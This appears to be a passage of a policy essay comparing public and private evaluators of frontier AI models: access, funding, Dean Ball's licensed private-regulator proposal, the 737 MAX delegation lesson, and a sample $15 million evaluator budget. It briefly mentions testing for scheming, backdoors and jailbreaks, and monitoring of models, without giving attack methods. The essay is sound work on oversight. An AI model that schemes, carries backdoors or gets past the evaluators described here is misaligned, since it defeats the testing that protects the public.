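Private evaluators cannot compel a developer to do anything, and neither can AISI or CAISI. A law can give a private auditor a right of access, as the draft Great American AI Act would, but the state would still impose the penalty for refusing. Acting on results also takes money that no evaluator has. MeriTalk reports that in November Senate appropriators proposed more than $60 million for CISA to fill critical posts, four times CAISI's total funding for 2026.

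### The case for replacement

Someone who wanted to close a public evaluator and leave its work to private ones would have to defend four premises:

1. Private evaluators have the skill.
2. They get adequate access.
3. They test what the public needs tested.
4. Their findings reach someone who can act.

All four conditions have to hold for the same task. An evaluator with excellent access to one company's monitoring but no knowledge of pathogens can't help evaluate biological weapons risks.

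#### Skill

The best evidence that private evaluators are skilled is that public bodies use their work. AISI took its time-horizon measure from METR, and CAISI got its chemistry test from Scale.

Representative Josh Gottheimer argued on 17 November 2026 that outside testers are useful to developers but can't take over the government's reviews, because they have too little capacity and don't hold the necessary security clearances. He has a stake in the question because he was promoting his own bill, which would give those reviews to the NSA. He is probably right about clearances. Whether he is right about capacity is less clear, because his objection that outside teams are small also applies to CAISI, and the NSA is not an obvious source of expertise in biology.

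The government could also ease both shortages by giving more private evaluators security clearances and paying them to expand. That would weaken Gottheimer's objection, but leave the evaluators dependent on officials for money and classified information.

#### Access

METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is the strongest support for this premise. A government team with a month on a finished model couldn't search the company's records or talk to the engineers who trained it.

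But this access is voluntary, and the companies that grant it are likely to be the ones with less to hide. A government that relied on private access alone would therefore know less about the developers that most need scrutiny.

#### Coverage

Private evaluators already study scheming, autonomy, hacking and biology without needing government direction. Competition might widen the range of topics. A specialist could concentrate on open-weight models or biological design tools, which a single public body might neglect.

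Private evaluators cover only what someone will fund or let them see. One gap in their coverage is backdoors in Chinese models. Another is whether a model could break into the software that American water companies use, which matters to the public but is of little interest to most donors. Private evaluators also can't design tests for a threat that only the intelligence agencies know about.

#### Findings that reach someone who can act

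The developer can usually act fastest, and private evaluators talk to developers regularly. Public bodies don't have a strong record of prompting action either. CAISI's tests, for example, had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a private body could have helped in that dispute. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded that month, he imagined independent experts who had probed the model and could certify that, although every model has jailbreaks, this one's weren't severe enough to justify pulling it.

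A certificate like that might reassure a worried official who was looking for a reason to wait. It probably would not have persuaded the officials who ignored CAISI, which is part of their own government. If hospitals or banks should be warned, a private evaluator may be unable to give them the details they need because the developer has redacted them.

The argument for replacing public evaluators with private ones works fairly well for general capability tests and forecasting, where skill is widespread and access matters less. At least one of its premises fails for weapons tests and for developers that refuse to cooperate.

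### Ball's warning about monopoly

Another argument for relying on private bodies is that government shouldn't have a monopoly on regulation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball objects that people who distrust monopolies almost everywhere else assume that regulation must be one. He expects a central AI regulator to attract lobbying from AI companies and from the professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, who might ask it to slow down products that compete with them.

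He also warned that Congress might underfund a public body even if both parties supported it. His example was the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which had wide support but too little money. CAISI's flat appropriation a year later fits that warning.

Ball proposes that a public commission license several private regulators. A developer could opt in to one, meet its standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model couldn't sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found a private regulator negligent, it could revoke the licence, and every developer under that regulator would lose its protection. Ball hopes this would stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

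The threat of revoking a private regulator's licence is least credible when that regulator covers many of the largest developers, which is also when the threat matters most. If one regulator covered four of the six largest developers, revoking its licence would expose the company that caused the harm and three others that might have done nothing wrong. A commission would hesitate to do that. It would also need its own technical staff to recognise negligence.

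Ball still sees a role for government testing. His list of useful safeguards includes developers giving their models to the government for national security tests before release, and in 2026 he called the NSA "quite excellent" at cyber security. He objected to the June executive order because intelligence agencies would test models the public might not know about, against standards nobody could see. He feared for civil liberties and thought a small group of busy officials would make worse decisions than a public debate could produce.

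The administration has done little to answer that. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced the framework's completion on 3 August but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date.

When Ball gave the interview, he was about to join OpenAI, a company the framework covers. But he had made the monopoly argument more than a year earlier, and it deserves an answer on its merits. The argument would also apply to METR if METR became the only organisation that developers gave access to.

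### The case for complementarity

Private and public evaluators would be complements if they achieved more together than the sum of what each achieved alone. Suppose private evaluators find six dangerous abilities in a year, but officials act on only one because no one in government understands the reports. Suppose also that a public body working alone finds two, and officials act on both. If officials act on five when the two evaluators work together, that is more than the total of three from each working alone. The gain comes from having people in government who can read a technical finding and tell whether it matters.

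Private evaluators supply methods and detailed knowledge of particular companies, and public evaluators can add classified information and access to ministers. The possibility of a compulsory government test may also make developers more willing to invite a private evaluator first.

Developers say they value public evaluators. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's expertise complements the company's own tests, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reports. These statements are modest evidence of public evaluators' value, because a company benefits when it can tell customers that the government has tested its model.

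American car safety is a more established case of public and private testing. Government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. Insurers also fund their own crash tests and lose money when the testing is too lenient. AI evaluation does not yet have private funders with that financial incentive.

#### An excuse for underfunding

The most serious objection to calling public and private evaluators complementary is that it can become a reason to underfund both. A legislator can cite METR's work as a reason not to hire more chemists at CAISI, and a donor can decide that testing is the government's job because CAISI already does it. Ball's argument could be used this way, since he was confident that philanthropists would fund private governance amply. CAISI's appropriation stayed flat in the year that private evaluators gained much more access, although nothing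 suggests that one caused the other.

The word "complement" is also too easy to use, because almost any two organisations in the same field can claim to complement each other. A useful claim would name a task that fails if either side stops, and the people on each side who do it. For example, "CAISI's two virologists review every question SecureBio writes" would let a budget committee see what it was cutting.

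Complementarity also breaks down if the two sides share the same faults, for example because both buy cyber tests from Irregular.

### What the 737 MAX shows about delegation

Aviation is a well-documented case of a regulator letting someone else do its technical work. Congress had required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to run a programme that delegates some aircraft certification to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America. Boeing employees called authorised representatives checked parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The plane entered service in 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

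Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. In 2016 one of the authorised representatives had raised concerns inside Boeing, including one about MCAS activating repeatedly. Business Jet Traveler, describing a House committee's investigation, reports that the representative didn't pass the concerns to the FAA and that Boeing didn't change the design adequately.

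#### What the FAA lost and what it kept

The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to a Transportation Department report described by World of Aviation. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees.

The FAA hadn't lost all its experts. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) cites the House Transportation Committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical staff "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) notes that the Democratic majority's staff wrote the findings, so a reader might discount the harsher language. The Transportation Department's report is less open to that objection.

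These two failures need different remedies. More engineers would have helped the FAA examine MCAS, but they wouldn't have helped when managers sided with Boeing. CAISI had a problem like the second one in June 2026, over the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

#### Where the comparison fails

The Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were more like a developer's own safety team than like METR. METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, so they can publish a critical report without losing their jobs. Governments already rely on results from developers' safety teams for their first warning.

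The FAA also had a power it could delegate, since it could refuse to certify an aircraft, but AISI and CAISI can't stop a model's release. An American or British government that relied on private evaluators would give up knowledge, and it has no veto if the evaluators miss something.

An embedded evaluator also depends on the company for information, and publication limits like Apollo Research's at OpenAI could keep an employee's concern within the company. A direct, confidential channel from embedded evaluators to a public body would help, as long as the developer couldn't punish them for using it.

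Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that the problem with the plane was that "it was compliant and not safe". A developer could likewise pass Illinois's audits and still be unsafe if its safety framework leaves out a danger nobody had foreseen when the company wrote it.

### Ways to combine public and private testing

**Contracting.** The government decides what it wants to know and pays a private evaluator to build or run the test. This suits chemistry questions, cyber ranges, and research on detecting backdoors and resisting attacks, much of which IFP thinks can happen outside government. The government must keep at least one specialist per subject who can write the specification and reject bad work, and an engineer who can rerun a sample. It should also own the questions and full transcripts. Otherwise it can't recheck old results when a fault like Irregular's is discovered.

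Secondment lets people move for a year or two without changing employer. American agencies can borrow staff from each other, sometimes at no charge, and from some outside organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. IFP regards both arrangements as stopgaps that wouldn't be enough even for a limited CAISI. It also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for things like fellowships. A fellow paid with a developer's money shouldn't test that developer's models.

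A government that relies on secondment needs permanent managers and good records, or it will lose its knowledge every two years when the secondees leave. Seconding government staff to private evaluators might be more valuable. If Anthropic agreed, an AISI engineer on METR's team there would learn things that no published report contains.

Under accreditation, the government approves evaluators and lets others hire them. It must keep the power to withdraw approval and a team that tests models itself. This is hard, and more governments are about to try it. Ball said in his June interview that Connecticut and Virginia had authorised studies or pilot programmes for independent verification organisations, and that a bill was pending in Ohio.

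Public and private evaluators that test the same model are partial substitutes, in the sense that each adds less when the other is also testing. Suppose each catches 60% of dangerous abilities. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. The second evaluator adds 24 percentage points, which is useful but much less than the 60 it would add on its own.

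A second tester adds less when both testers have the same blind spots. If 20% of dangers are invisible to both because they use the same tools, and each catches three-quarters of the remaining 80%, then each catches 60% of all dangers. Both miss the invisible 20% plus another 5% (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25), so the second tester raises the share caught by only 15 percentage points, to 75%. A government that pays for duplicate tests should insist on different software and test designs.

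Duplication also requires the most in-house capacity, because the public body needs a full team and a secure environment in that field. The expense is worthwhile for findings that could lead to drastic action, such as keeping a model off the market. A disagreement between the two teams can also be useful, because officials then know that at least one test has a problem.

### An example with $15 million

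Suppose a public body has $15 million every year and no power to compel access. It has to decide which tests to run and which to buy. IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee, plus 10% for other overheads, gives $385,000 per person. One reasonable budget looks like this:

| Use | Staff | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests with classified knowledge | 6 | 2.3 |
| Running cyber tests | 6 | 2.3 |
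| Foreign open-weight models | 4 | 1.5 |
| Reviewing and rerunning outside tests | 4 | 1.5 |
| Secure environments and live monitoring | 3 | 1.2 |
| Director, briefings and administration | 3 | 1.2 |
| Contracts for two new cyber ranges | | 1.5 |
| Contracts for chemistry and biology questions | | 0.8 |
| Grants for backdoor research and forecasts | | 0.7 |
| Computing | | 1.5 |
| Reserve for urgent tests | | 0.5 |
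| Total | 26 | 15.0 |

The government body runs the weapons tests itself because nobody else can. For general capabilities, its reviewers read what METR and Epoch AI publish and rerun the tests behind the most important results, rather than building their own. It asks embedded evaluators for briefings instead of inspecting developers from the inside.

Contracts cost about 30% as much as staff and overheads, three times the proportion in IFP's estimate. A small body has more reason to contract out work because it can't employ a specialist in every subject.

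The choice between building and buying is closest for the cyber ranges. If four people need five months to build one, the labour costs about $640,000, compared with the $750,000 budgeted for each range bought. But employing four people for a full year costs $1.54 million, about the same as buying two ranges, so building two saves money only if the staff have other useful work for the remaining two months. I expect the choice to depend on hiring, since a body that can't find four good range builders has to buy.

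Deciding how to spend the computing budget is harder. At the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, AISI's short hacking tasks cost about $89,000 per model, so testing eight models would cost $712,000. At a billion tokens, or $5,000, per attempt, the rest of the budget would pay for a single model to attempt 30 very long tasks five times each. Question sets cost much less. At 10,000 tokens per question, one run through 600 chemistry questions would cost $30.

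Suppose $5 million of this money was a loan, and it runs out. The body would do better to keep 20 people for $7.7 million, spend $1 million on computing and cut contracts and grants from $3 million to $1.3 million than to cut staff. Salaries are the largest item, and contractors could go on delivering tests without the staff, but nobody could check those tests. On the reduced budget, the body could afford one new cyber range a year. If models improved as quickly as they did in 2026, they might solve it on every attempt within months.
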